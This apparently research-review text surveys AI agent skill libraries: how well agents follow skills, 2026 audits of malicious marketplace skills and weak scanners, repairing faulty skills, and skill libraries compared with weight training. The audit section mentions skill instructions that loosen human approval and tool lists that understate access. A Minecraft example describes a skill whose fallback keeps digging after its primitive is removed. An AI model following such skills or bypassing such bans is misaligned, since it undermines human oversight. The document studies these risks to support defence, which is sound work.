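Putting the whole skill in the prompt from the start made agents more likely to use it. It made little difference to how well they followed the skill once they had opened it, so missing the file doesn't fully explain the low compliance. Agents generally followed prohibitions better than procedures, except in security and compliance skills, where they carried out many of the required steps but were worst at respecting the limits.

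Agents also used skills where they didn't apply. *Skill-Use* gave six models 53 tasks that were related to a skill's subject but didn't call for its procedure. The models that followed skills best on suitable tasks tended to be worse at ignoring them on these tasks. Six models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that an agent that follows skills well may still use them when they are irrelevant.

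Code is easier to predict than written instructions. If a program checks for a pickaxe before mining, the check runs every time execution reaches it, and a reader can see any path that avoids it. The model may not follow the same check when it is a written instruction. *Skill-Use* didn't test equivalent programs, so it doesn't measure the difference. Adding a script to a package helps only if the agent runs it instead of writing its own version.

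### Faulty and malicious skills in public collections

A skill from a marketplace may have a careless or hostile author. Five large audits in 2026 tried to measure how common such skills are. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned for security weaknesses, while *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) counted skills that its researchers had confirmed as malicious. Holzbauer and colleagues checked whether skills that scanners had already flagged made sense in the software projects they came from. Koc and colleagues compared ClawHub's own verdicts with the results of three scanners. In the most recent audit, *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models read each skill's files and ran nearly all the skills in an isolated environment.

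| Audit | Skills examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 | 26.1% had a weakness, and 5.2% had a serious one that suggested malice |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 confirmed as malicious (0.16%) |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 2,887 flagged cases | 15 still suspicious in context (0.52%) |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | ClawHub judged 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious |
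| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | 2.1% suspicious and 3.3% malicious |

The results differ so much partly because the audits counted different things. Liu and colleagues included careless practices, such as failing to specify which version of another program a skill needs. In the audit by Pandey and colleagues, about a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were tools for attacking computer systems, which security testers also use. The count of 157 is a minimum because it comes from running only the 4,287 skills that an earlier scan had marked as suspicious.

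Marketplace warnings are a poor guide to which skills are harmful. Holzbauer and colleagues found that ClawHub's scanners flagged 46.8% of its skills, compared with 23.0% on Skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory. Nearly all the flagged skills they examined looked reasonable in the context of their projects, so most of the warnings were probably false. The 0.52% estimate for harmful skills may still be too low, because a harmful skill can fit its project.

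False warnings are hard to avoid when malicious skills are rare. If 160 of 100,000 skills are malicious, roughly the confirmed share, a scanner that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 128 malicious skills and 4,992 harmless ones. Only 2.5% of its warnings will be correct.

Scanners vary in how much they catch. Liu and colleagues tested their scanner on 200 skills labelled by hand. It found 82.5% of the skills that had a weakness, and 86.7% of its warnings were correct. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) tested two scanners from large vendors on instructions that loosen human approval. Together they caught about half of these instructions, and only 28% of their warnings were correct.

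Scanners also give conflicting results. When Koc and colleagues compared three scanners, 52.8% of ClawHub's skills were flagged by at least one, but only 0.69% by all three. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by just one scanner. The scanners look for different things. One searches files for known malware, for example, and another examines what the instructions would have an agent do. About a quarter of the skills that ClawHub judged malicious were not flagged by any of the three.

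Reading a skill and running it also turned up different problems. In the audit by Pandey and colleagues, models that read the files flagged 303 skills as threats, and models that examined records of the test runs flagged 44. Only 11 skills were flagged by both. Judging by their files, about half of all the skills could run commands on the user's computer, but only about one in twelve did so during a test run. A single run takes only one path through a skill, which is also a limit of Voyager's critic.

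Each of these audits would have missed most of the faults in Voyager's five programs, because they looked for malicious code and security weaknesses, not functional errors such as a missing check for coal.

### Can reviewers keep up?

Careful human reading works on a small scale. Pandey and colleagues drew 140 skills at random from the 5,971 that their scanner had passed, and reviewers who read every file in them found no missed threats. If 2.1% of the passed skills had been threats, the chance of finding none in 140 would have been 0.979<sup>140</sup>, or about 5%, so the true share is probably below 2.1%. That still allows for up to about 125 missed threats, compared with the 338 skills that the scanner flagged.

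Pandey and colleagues had not finished checking the flagged skills by hand, so they don't report how many were flagged correctly. When they scanned 89 skills again, the verdict stayed the same 84% of the time. Metano Labs, where Pandey works, makes the scanner.

Reading every skill in a large collection would take too long. Liu and colleagues spent two person-months labelling 500 skills. At that rate, one person would need about 79 years to label the 238,180 skills that Holzbauer and colleagues collected. One marketplace appeared to grow from 15,082 to 73,193 skills in a month, though part of that increase may reflect a more thorough search. Reviewing that many additions in a month would take more than 200 people working full time. A company that installs ten skills can read all of them, so whether reviewers can keep up depends on the size of the library.

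Reviewers who save time by reading only a summary of each skill can miss some of what it can do. The skill-package format lets authors list tools that the agent may use without asking for confirmation, but the list doesn't stop the agent from using other tools. Only 12.7% of the skills with a readable header had such a list. Pandey and colleagues compared these lists with the contents of the packages and found that 59% left out something the skill could do, while only 22% matched.

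What a skill does can also change after someone has reviewed it. Of the 2,871 skills that depended on other software, 99% did not specify a version for at least one dependency. The next installation may therefore bring in different code even if the skill's own files have not changed.

### Reading weights

Reviewers of skills stored in weights have much less to read. Li's survey lists three systems that store skills only in added weights, and the only check it gives for them is a behavioural probe, in which reviewers set the model tasks and watch what it does. Researchers can sometimes identify what a pattern of activity inside a network represents, but they have no general method for turning weights into a procedure a person could read line by line.

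An agent with a readable skill library still needs behavioural tests, because the model's weights determine when the agent uses each skill. Reading the library reduces how much those tests have to cover. For example, someone who reads craftWoodenPlanks can see that it fails when the agent has no logs. If the same skill were in the weights, a tester would find that fault only by starting the agent without logs.

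## Can a faulty skill be corrected by editing it?

Editing can usually correct a faulty skill if the skill is a program. A person or a model can change the faulty line, and every later call will run the new version. But the edit can break other skills that rely on the old behaviour. Deleting a skill may not remove it for good, because the model can often write the same program again.

### Editing, deleting, restoring and blocking

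Someone who finds a fault like the one in craftWoodenPlanks has four options.

| Correction | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the skill | Later calls run the new code | The new code may have faults, or may not suit the skills that call it |
| Delete it | That copy never runs again | Skills that call it fail, and the model may write it again |
| Return to an earlier version | The old code comes back exactly | The old code may have its own faults, or may no longer suit a changed website or tool |
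| Block it | The harness refuses to install or run it | The same as for deletion, though the file remains for inspection |

None of these undoes what the program has already done. The guarantees are also weaker for skills written in natural language, because an edit ensures only that the model reads different words.

An installer can block a skill before it reaches the agent. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes one that rejects any version of a skill that requires more access than the user's security policy allows. This works only if the installer knows what access the skill needs, and the tool lists in public skills often understate it.

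Blocking a skill should also remove its description from the prompt. In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) examined 81 cases in which an agent answered a question about financial documents correctly without a skill library but failed it with one. In 14 of them, the agent had not opened any skill, and the descriptions alone seemed to have changed its behaviour.

Wang and colleagues describe no separate procedure for correcting a skill that Voyager has stored. A person could restore an old version from the copy that stays on disk, but GPT-4 could overwrite any manual repair by writing another function with the same name.

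### People as critics

People can also correct a program before it enters the library. Wang and colleagues tried this on building tasks, which Voyager's curriculum normally excludes. A person replaced the critic, looked at the structure and described what was wrong with it. GPT-4 then revised the code from the previous round. In another arrangement, the person replaced the curriculum and split the building into smaller steps.

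With this help, the agent built a house and a Nether portal, a frame that leads to another part of the game. Wang and colleagues show pictures of the progress but don't report how often the agent succeeded or how many corrections it needed. The person only had to see the fault and describe it, without knowing JavaScript.

### How a repair spreads

A chain of three skills shows how far the effects of an edit can spread. The example uses invented steps for craftWoodenPickaxe and assumes that a crafting table is nearby.

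```
craftWoodenPlanks:
    look for a log in the inventory
    if there is none, mine one
    craft four planks from the log found in the first step

craftWoodenPickaxe:
    craftWoodenPlanks
    craftWoodenPlanks
    craft sticks from two planks
    craft a pickaxe from three planks and two sticks

mineCobblestone:
    if there is no pickaxe, craftWoodenPickaxe
    mine eight blocks of stone
```

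If the agent starts with nothing, craftWoodenPlanks mines a log but doesn't check the inventory again, so it stops with an error. The error also stops the two programs above it in the call chain, and the agent gets no cobblestone. Adding one line to craftWoodenPlanks that checks the inventory again fixes all three programs. The agent then gets eight planks from two calls, more than the five it needs for the pickaxe.

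Another edit might try to save wood by making craftWoodenPlanks do nothing if the agent already has planks. A test of that skill from an empty inventory still passes, because the agent ends up with four planks. But the second call to it in craftWoodenPickaxe no longer adds any, so the agent is one plank short. As a result, mineCobblestone fails whenever the agent starts with nothing, even though it is two skills away from the edit and nobody has changed its code.

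A tester can catch this by running every skill that calls the edited one, directly or through others. The more a library reuses its own code, the more skills there are to test, and the more good or harm an edit can do. In a 2026 rerun of Voyager with a small open model, almost no skill called another, so a repair or a new fault would have affected little beyond the edited skill. Three of the five programs that Wang and colleagues published do call other skills, so the original library may have reused more of its code.

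### Repairing programs in Minecraft

That rerun comes from *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (Shi, Yuan and Liu, 2026), the most detailed test of repairing code skills. Its Minecraft agent, PSN, also writes JavaScript skills, but it records which skill called which and the state of the game before and after each call. When a task fails, a model goes through this record from the top skill down and notes what each skill did wrong. It then edits the skills from the bottom up, so that it can adapt each skill to changes in the ones it calls.

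In one case, the skill ensureRawIronAndFuel called ensureFuel and then continued without enough fuel. The model edited both skills. ensureRawIronAndFuel now counts the coal and charcoal, and ensureFuel stops with an error if it can't get enough. The published code suggests that this repair could cause a new fault. The old ensureFuel also accepted oak and birch logs, but the new one accepts them only if the caller asks for them by name, so another skill that used to work with logs could now fail in a forest without coal.

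With GPT-5-mini, PSN made a diamond tool in all six runs, after 35 rounds on average. With repair switched off, it made none in three runs. If repair had no effect, the chance that the three failures among these nine runs would all be the runs without repair is 1 in 84. This is stronger evidence for repair than Voyager's 2023 ablation was for having a library. Voyager succeeded in two of six runs with the same model. But Shi and colleagues compared the agents by rounds, and PSN used about 3.5 times as many tokens per task, so part of its lead over Voyager may come from extra computation.

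On six steps through the tool tree, PSN's success rate was 67% on the first attempt, 83% by the second and 100% by the third. Odyssey's human-written skills succeeded on all six at the first attempt. Repair brought the agent's own programs up to the same level on these tasks, but it relied on information from failed attempts.

Most repairs changed more than one skill. With GPT-5-mini, 57% of 204 repairs did, changing 2.7 skills on average. With the weaker Qwen3-Coder-Next, 81% of 78 repairs did, changing 5.0 on average. Yet only about 17% of the recorded errors concerned what one skill needed from another. The most common error was miscounting materials, which appeared in half the records. Some repairs probably fixed separate faults in several skills, but the weaker model may also have edited skills that were not at fault.

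Unnecessary edits can damage a skill that works. Shi and colleagues found that without protection, failures elsewhere led the model to keep rewriting reliable skills, and the agent's success rate went up and down. PSN therefore edits a skill with probability

*P* = 0.9 × σ(5 × (0.6 − *V*)) + 0.1,

where *V* is the skill's success rate minus an allowance for having seen few runs, and σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>). A skill with *V* = 0.2 has an 89% chance of an edit when a failure points to it, and one with *V* = 0.9 has a 26% chance. This protects good programs, but it also delays the repair of a rare fault. A skill like craftWoodenPlanks could have a high success rate and stay faulty for some time.

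PSN can also undo changes. It checks the last three tasks that involved the affected skills and restores the old code if the success rate drops by more than 20%. With three tasks, one extra failure is enough to trigger this. PSN undid changes in 3.1% of rounds with GPT-5-mini and 6.7% with Qwen. These figures don't measure how often changes broke something, because the check misses any damage outside those three tasks. PSN undid some changes because of errors in reorganising the code, not a drop in success.

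### What a repair breaks

Repairing a written skill can have side effects even if only one instruction changes. *Synapse* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats a written skill as a partial program. The system identifies the instructions and conditions in the text, determines which ones are related, and edits one instruction at a time.

One skill contained an instruction to leave out units when reading a value from a document, so the agent answered "41,809.82" where the document gave "41,809.82 crores", which is ten million times as large. Synapse repaired the instruction using similar failures, and the agent then answered correctly. But after the edit, the agent began adding a comma after "Pounds" on a receipt with an amount written in words, which made a previously correct answer wrong. The agent had not reported using the edited instruction on that receipt, and Synapse tested the receipt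 only because the agent had used a neighbouring instruction on it.

Synapse still accepted the repair because it increased the number of correct answers on a separate set of tests. This rule suits someone who wants the best average score, but it would also accept a repair that fixed three minor errors and caused one serious one. On new questions, the repaired skills scored 4.3 to 14.7 percentage points higher than the originals in reading documents and 4.8 to 9.6 points higher in mathematics.

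*Agent Skills Under Change* (Yuan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens over a series of updates. There had been little evidence on this before. Ding and colleagues found no benchmark up to May 2026 that followed skills through several rounds of feedback. Yuan and colleagues count an update as successful only if the affected tasks work again, the unaffected tasks still work, and the agent follows the new rules and produces the required output.

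The main experiments used a simpler check, which compares the updated skill with its expected contents. There were four series of 16 steps, in which 52 steps required a new edit and 12 required a return to an earlier version. In one method, the model rewrote the whole skill each time, and the contents were right at 56 of the 64 steps. All eight failures came from a single mistake, which stayed in the skill from step 8 to step 15. A saved version also contained the mistake, so restoring that version brought it back. Restoring an old version therefore helps only if somebody checked it properly before saving it.

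The other method made small edits, tested them and restored saved versions directly. It was right at all 64 steps and used 96% fewer tokens. In a separate comparison, Yuan and colleagues required each edit to name the kind of requirement it changed, such as a fact or a tool's interface. With Qwen3.7-Plus, the number of edits that passed the first check rose from 32 to 51 out of 52, and with GLM-5.2 it rose from 37 to 43. Much of the gain came from a drop in edits that the software couldn't read. If each unreadable edit counts as a failure, GLM-5.2 had five other failures both with and without the requirement.

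None of these experiments gives a clean rate at which repairs break other tasks, and the nearest figure is for adding skills. Tank and Nama tested 18 combinations of a skill library, an agent and a set of office tasks. The libraries fixed 553 failures but caused 324 new ones, which cancelled 59% of the gain. Every library broke at least two tasks. Some of the new failures must be due to chance, because the agent attempted each task only once under each condition. An agent with a 50% chance of success on a task would pass without the library and fail with it a quarter of the time, even if the library had no effect.

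### Deleting a program and removing an ability

Deleting a program stops the agent from reusing that code, but it doesn't remove the ability if the model can write the program again. Judging by Voyager's results without its library, GPT-4 would probably have needed only a few extra rounds if any one skill had been deleted. The fault could also return, since the critic might well accept the same code again.

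Deleting skills can matter more on harder tasks. *Beyond Gain* (2026) compared runs of 83 SkillsBench tasks with and without automatically retrieved skills, using two Qwen models in two harnesses. The agents succeeded with the skills in 19% of the comparisons, and in about two thirds of those they failed without them. One failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, but these agents depended on their skills much more than Voyager did.

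To stop an agent from doing something, a person has to restrict its possible actions as well as its stored programs. Removing a control primitive may not be enough. Shi and colleagues describe a stored skill, ensureFlint, that used mineBlock to dig up gravel but switched to Mineflayer's own digging function if mineBlock was missing. If someone had removed mineBlock to prevent digging, ensureFlint would have kept digging. PSN's model later deleted the fallback because it hid failures. A reliable ban would have to be enforced where no program can bypass it, such as in the game server's permissions.

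### Correcting the weights instead

Developers with access to a model's weights can correct the model itself. In fine-tuning, they train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. Model editing changes selected weights to alter a particular fact, and unlearning tries to remove some knowledge or ability. These methods can correct faults that editing the library cannot, such as a tendency to omit the second inventory check, which could affect any program the model writes.

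Skills stored in a model's weights are hard to edit separately because the same weights serve many abilities. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested repairs meant to make small skills of this kind work in combination. The repairs improved accuracy on the combinations but largely erased the edited skill. In one library for a model with half a billion parameters, they also did little for combinations that the repair had not covered. Testing each skill alone would have passed 70 of 72 trained copies of the digit skills, yet every pair interfered when the model had to apply both in one call. Results from such small models and artificial tasks may not apply to large models, but they show that testing one skill at a time can miss faults in weights as well as in programs.

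Unlearning can also fail in much the same way as deleting a program. A model may stop showing an ability while its weights still contain most of what the ability requires, and a little further training can then restore the ability.

Developers can restore earlier weights as exactly as earlier code, by reloading the old file. But reloading weights also discards everything else the model has learned since, whereas in a skill library developers can restore one program and keep the rest. An edit to a code skill is also easier to review, because a person can compare the old and new lines. Training is the better fix when the fault is in how the model chooses or writes its programs.

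*GraphSkillAA* (2026) suggests keeping procedures that change often outside the model and training the model on those that have passed repeated tests. Correcting a procedure after training would mean retraining the model, so training suits procedures that are unlikely to change.

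## How does adding programs compare with training the weights?

Adding a program takes one successful attempt and leaves the rest of the agent unchanged. Training takes thousands of attempts and adjusts the whole model, but it raised scores much more in the few experiments that compared the two methods on the same model and tasks, all of which used small open models. In a well-known Minecraft comparison, the agent that stores text did better, but the agents differed in so many ways that the result is weak evidence about either method.

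### One new entry or many small adjustments

When Voyager learns to make a wooden pickaxe, it adds one file to its library and leaves GPT-4's weights unchanged. The next call to that skill runs exactly the stored code.

Reinforcement learning instead updates the weights after scored attempts. The basic form of the update, called a policy gradient, is

θ ← θ + α × *A* × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*).

Here θ stands for the weights, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model takes action *a* in situation *s*. The gradient, ∇, gives the direction to move each weight to make that action more likely. The step size α is small. *A*, the advantage, measures how much better the attempt went than usual.

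Many of the experiments below use a version called GRPO, in which the model attempts the same task several times and each attempt's advantage is

*A* = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts, of which two succeed and earn a reward of 1, and six fail and earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58.

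A toy model with a single weight *w* shows how small one training step is. The probability that it starts by crafting a table is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*w*</sup>), which is 50% when *w* = 0. One of the successful attempts started that way. The gradient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so with a step size of 0.1 the weight rises by 0.1 × 1.73 × 0.5 = 0.087, and the probability rises from 50% to 52.2%. A real model has billions of weights, and the update changes a great many of them slightly, including weights that other abilities depend on.

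If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This is one reason training on hard tasks needs so much practice. A library needs only one success to store a program, but if that success was lucky, the stored program can be faulty. Training combines many attempts, so a single fluke has little influence.

### The race for a diamond

Zhu and colleagues compared *Ghost in the Minecraft* (GITM), their agent that stores plans, with two trained agents. OpenAI's VPT learned from videos of people playing, and Google DeepMind's DreamerV3 learned from its own play without human examples.

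| Agent | Games with a diamond | Time limit per game | Reported training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GITM | 67.5% | 10 minutes | 2 days on one 32-core CPU node |
| VPT | 20% | 20 minutes | 6,480 GPU-days |
| DreamerV3 | 0.01% | 30 minutes | 17 GPU-days |

GITM's reported success rate rose from 35% to 47.5% within its first 5,000 steps of practice, or about four minutes of play at 20 steps a second. Agents that learn by training their weights usually need tens of millions of steps to reach a noticeable success rate.

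The time limits put GITM at a disadvantage, since it had the fewest minutes, but most of the other differences favour it. The two days don't include the training of GPT-3.5, which already knew a good deal about Minecraft, or the computers OpenAI used to run the model each time GITM needed a plan. GITM started its practice at 35% because it had that model, the recipes and the wiki, whereas DreamerV3 started from scratch.

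GITM also had an easier problem. Hand-written scripts carry out its actions, it crafts items by calling a function in the game's interface, and it doesn't have to interpret the picture on the screen. A trained agent has to work out from that picture where things are and produce every turn and step itself. Zhu and colleagues mainly followed DreamerV3 in setting the block-breaking speed, so GITM's faster block-breaking doesn't explain its lead over DreamerV3.

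Without the wiki, the recipes and its memory, GITM found a diamond in only 5% of games, less often than VPT. VPT made iron tools almost as often as the full GITM, so it fell behind mostly at the last step, finding the diamond.

Wang and colleagues declined to compare Voyager with agents that play from the screen because of differences like these. Zhu and colleagues' table is still useful to somebody who wants diamonds and has access to the game's interface, since hand-written scripts and a language model can clearly get them with fewer resources. But the table can't show whether storing plans is a better way to learn than training, because the agents also differ in almost every other way.

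### Agents that play from the screen

The DreamerV3 figure is also out of date. In the 2024 version of their paper, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, 2023) report that every agent they trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at 20 steps a second. Only 0.4% of games ended with a diamond, but an agent plays thousands of games during training. The 0.4% rate is 40 times the one in Zhu and colleagues' table but still far below GITM's.

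Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned to find diamonds without playing the game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first trained a world model, a network that predicts the next video frames from the player's actions. They then trained it to predict recorded players' actions and the rewards that followed. Finally, the agent practised by reinforcement learning inside the world model's predictions. This suits robots, because practising in the real world can be slow or dangerous for them.

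Getting a diamond this way takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, chosen from the picture on the screen. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of games and found a diamond in 0.7%. It used a hundredth of the data and still did better than the version of VPT that also learned only from recordings. The VPT that reached 20% had also practised in the game. Training Dreamer 4 still took substantial computing, since the model has two billion parameters and was trained on 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU chips.

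Dreamer 4 takes the task as an input, so the same network can be used for several goals. This weakens one of Zhu and colleagues' arguments against training, that a trained agent's goal is fixed in its weights. Dreamer 4 also needs only a small amount of video with recorded actions, and can gain most of its knowledge of the game from video without them.

These agents learn fine motor control, which Voyager leaves to code written by people. If an activity has no such code, someone has to write it first. A program also has to contain every quick reaction in advance, because a large language model that takes seconds to answer can't choose 20 actions a second. A trained network can respond to each new frame. However, a program doesn't need a neural network while it runs.

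An agent can combine adding programs with training weights. Wang and colleagues suggest that Voyager could use a trained controller such as VPT if code could call it, and JARVIS-1 already combines stored plans with such a controller.

### A library and training on the same model

Two text-based tests allow a clean comparison, which Minecraft does not. *SkillRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists results for one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on ALFWorld, the text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The paper's own system, also called SkillRL, combines a library of written skills with training.

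| Method | Stored text | Trained weights | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | no | no | 14.8% | 7.8% |
| ReAct (reasoning before each action) | no | no | 31.2% | 19.5% |
| Reflexion | yes | no | 42.7% | 28.8% |
| ExpeL | yes | no | 46.3% | 11.2% |
| GRPO | no | yes | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GRPO with Mem0, a memory system | yes | yes | 54.7% | 37.5% |
| SkillRL | yes | yes | 89.9% | 72.7% |

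Training the weights without a library beat every method that stored text and left the weights unchanged, by more than 30 points on both tests. Adding a poorly suited memory to training lowered its scores. In the same comparison, MemRL, which applies reinforcement learning to the memory and never changes the model, reached only 21.4% on ALFWorld.

If each of SkillRL's 150 training steps used 16 tasks with eight attempts at each, training involved about 19,000 attempts, far more than the methods that only store text need. The training tasks also came from the same simulations as the test tasks, which should favour training. A 7-billion-parameter model may also be poor at following stored advice. GPT-4o scored 48.0% on ALFWorld with no library and no extra training, more than the small model scored with any text-only method.

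The skills in this comparison are also prose. The best evidence on code skills comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested the larger Qwen2.5-32B on AppWorld, where an agent writes Python to complete tasks in simulated apps. Prompting the model to write and reuse functions, without training it, lowered its completion rate from 39.2% as an ordinary agent to 30.7%. GRPO training without a library raised the rate to 69.2%.

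### Training a model to write code skills

The SAGE system trains the model to use its library well. While solving a task, the agent writes a function, calls it immediately and saves it if it runs without an error. During training, the agent works on two similar tasks in a row and can use functions from the first in the second. If it completes both and uses a function from the first in the second, it receives a reward of 2 instead of 1 for each task. This rewards the agent for writing functions that are useful later, which an ordinary reward for one task can't do.

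The model reached only 40.7% when trained with SAGE's reinforcement learning alone, so Wang, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned it on solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet before applying the reinforcement learning. They tested the model after each stage, both with the library working normally and with it kept empty. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios of three, and the last two columns show the share of scenarios in which the agent completed all three tasks.

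| Stage | Tasks, with library | Tasks, empty library | Scenarios, with library | Scenarios, empty library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 30.7% | 34.7% | 19.6% | 14.9% |
| Fine-tuned on Claude's solutions | 55.2% | 54.8% | 41.7% | 39.9% |
| SAGE | 72.0% | 71.4% | 60.7% | 54.8% |

With the library empty, training raised the share of completed tasks by 36.7 points. Filling the library added only 0.6 points to that share, but it added 5.9 points to the share of whole scenarios completed, so it made the agent more consistent across similar tasks.

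Ding and colleagues point out that, with systems of this kind, it is unclear whether the skills or the model improved. For SAGE, the empty-library test shows fairly clearly that it was mostly the model.

SAGE wrote 59% fewer tokens per task than the agent trained by GRPO without a library (1,475 against 3,613). With an empty library it wrote 1,937, so more than three quarters of this saving also came from training, perhaps because the model had learned from Claude's shorter solutions. The library's own contribution is clearer in the number of steps, which fell from 16.0 to 12.1.

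These results also depend on finding the right functions. In the main test, the software had information about which tasks belonged to the same scenario. When it instead chose functions by comparing embeddings of the skills, as a harness like Voyager's does, the agent completed 66.3% of the tasks, fewer than with no stored functions. Matching the wording of the new task to earlier tasks raised this to 72.0%.

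An auditor can read SAGE's functions as easily as Voyager's, but can learn little from them about where the agent's ability comes from, because deleting them all would hardly change which tasks it can complete. SAGE also saves a function after a weaker test than Voyager's critic, one that checks only for errors.

### Training a model to follow written skills

SkillRL stores short written principles, each with a name and a note on when it applies. OpenAI's o3 model writes them from a smaller model's successes and failures. Xia and colleagues then fine-tune the smaller model on o3's demonstrations of how to use the skills, and train it further with GRPO. The library grew from 55 skills to 100 during training, as o3 added skills for the kinds of task the smaller model still did badly.

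SkillRL's 12.3-point lead over GRPO on ALFWorld depends on fine-tuning on o3's demonstrations, which the GRPO agent never received. When Xia and colleagues skipped this fine-tuning but kept the library, success fell to 65.2%, well below the 77.6% for GRPO alone. This casts doubt on their claim that the lead comes directly from the skills. In a fair test, both agents would get the demonstrations and only one would get the library. SAGE's developers ran such a test and report that SAGE still performed better.

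The ablation that Xia and colleagues call "without skill library" doesn't settle the matter, because it replaced the skills with raw records of past attempts, which are long and can distract the model. It reached 61.7%. The table also has no score for o3 itself. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) usefully tests the models that write the skills on the tasks themselves, so readers can judge how much of the student's performance might come from its teacher.

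A hundred short principles are easy to read. For example, "No Appliance Before Object" means the agent should find an object before going to the appliance that will heat or cool it. But almost every decision still depends on the model, and training has changed how the model responds to such text. A reader can't assume that another model, or the same model before training, would act the same way with the same library.

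### Training the skills in and removing the library

Some researchers use skills only as a training aid. In this approach, called skill internalization, the model begins training with the skills in its prompt and learns to work without them.

Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL0*, withdraw the skills in stages. With *N* skill files and *S* stages, the prompt at stage *s* may contain at most

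*N* × (*S* − *s*) / (*S* − 1)

files, rounded up. With six files and three stages, the limits are six, three and zero. At regular intervals, the software tests the model with and without each file on matching tasks. It removes files that no longer help and keeps the most helpful of the rest, up to the limit. Lu and colleagues describe this as withdrawing a skill only when the model no longer benefits from it. That isn't quite right, because the limit falls on schedule even if every file still helps.

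*SKILLC* (2026) describes a system that keeps comparing attempts with and without the skills, and retires the skills for a type of task when the gap closes rather than on a fixed schedule. On ALFWorld, it retired the skills for all six task types this way, at irregular intervals. *SIRI* (2026) describes a system that trains the model to repeat, without the skills in its prompt, the actions it took with them. It does this only for attempts in which the skills improved the result, and gives the most weight to the actions that seem to have helped most.

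Lu and colleagues compared SKILL0 with other methods on ALFWorld and on seven sets of questions that the agent answers by searching for information. All the methods use 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, but SKILL0 uses the version that accepts images.

| Method | Skills in the prompt at test time | ALFWorld | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills without training | yes | 48.4% | 20.1% |
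| GRPO | no | 81.8% | 41.9% |
| SkillRL | yes | 89.9% | 47.1% |
| SKILL0 | no | 89.8% | 44.4% |

On ALFWorld, SKILL0 used no library at test time and still matched SkillRL. It also beat AgentOCR, a trained agent that uses images in the same way but never had skills, by 8.6 points. This is good evidence that skills can improve a model during training and then be removed without lowering its performance.

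The results on the search questions are less convincing, because SKILL0's lead over GRPO comes entirely from one of the seven sets, Bamboogle, where it scored 66.9% against GRPO's 37.6%. On the other six, SKILL0 averaged 40.6% and GRPO 42.7%.

Dropping the library saves tokens at every step, but it explains only part of the difference between SkillRL and SKILL0. With a 3-billion-parameter model, SkillRL, which keeps the library, used 2,210 tokens of context per step, and SKILL0, which drops it, used 380. GRPO, which has no skills and reads ordinary text, used 1,020. About a third of the saving therefore comes from compressing the agent's history into an image, not from dropping the library.

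Training skills into a model can also make it call the skills left in its library less often. *SkillCore* (2026) trained models to absorb skills that apply to many tasks, then tested them on tasks that called for a specific skill from a library. An 8-billion-parameter model called the right kind of skill 50.0% of the time before training and 13.2% afterwards. For a 72-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 65.4% to 7.0%. When the models did call a skill, they usually picked the correct one, so the problem was that they often didn't call one.

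Mixing examples of skill use into the training largely fixed this. With the default mixture, the smaller model called skills 52.6% of the time, slightly more than before training. The mixture also weakened internalization somewhat. The win rate that *SkillCore* uses to measure it fell from 82.8% to 75.9%.

Internalization removes most of what makes a library inspectable. After SKILL0's last stage, an auditor has nothing to read except the old skill files, which describe what the researchers wanted the model to learn. The model may have learned a different procedure that scores equally well. Checking that performance is the same with and without the skills, as *SKILLC*'s system does, can't detect such a difference. The old files are still worth keeping, because a tester can turn each rule in them into a test of the trained model. With partial internalization, the library remains readable,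 but the agent may have stopped using it.

### Do libraries prevent forgetting?

A network that learns new tasks can lose old abilities, because training changes weights that the old tasks relied on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. GRPO training often guards against it with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. SkillRL uses this penalty, while SAGE leaves it out.

Wang and colleagues say that Voyager's skill library reduces forgetting. This must be true in a narrow sense, since adding one file doesn't alter the others unless the new function has the same name as an old one. But they didn't measure forgetting, for example by sending the agent back to its earliest tasks after 160 rounds. The nearest evidence is the test in a new world, where the agent did better with its stored programs than without them.

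An intact program is useful only if the agent can find it and it still works. As a library grows, retrieval often gets worse, so a stored program may never reach the prompt. Li notes that libraries also become outdated as tasks, tools, models and safety requirements change. For example, some of ASI's web functions failed when the numbers assigned to a page's buttons and boxes changed.

A model can also seem to have forgotten a skill that is still in its weights. *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026) studied models that learned skills one after another, with no label at test time to show which skill a request needed. Sometimes the model no longer connected a request with the right skill but could still carry out the skill once the researchers reactivated it. This is much like a retrieval failure in a library, but harder to diagnose. Anyone can open a library and check whether a program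 is there, while the researchers needed a special experiment to show that the skill had survived in the weights.

One remedy is to give each skill its own small set of added weights, so that learning a new skill can't overwrite an old one. But the system then has to choose the right set for each request, and it can choose the wrong one.

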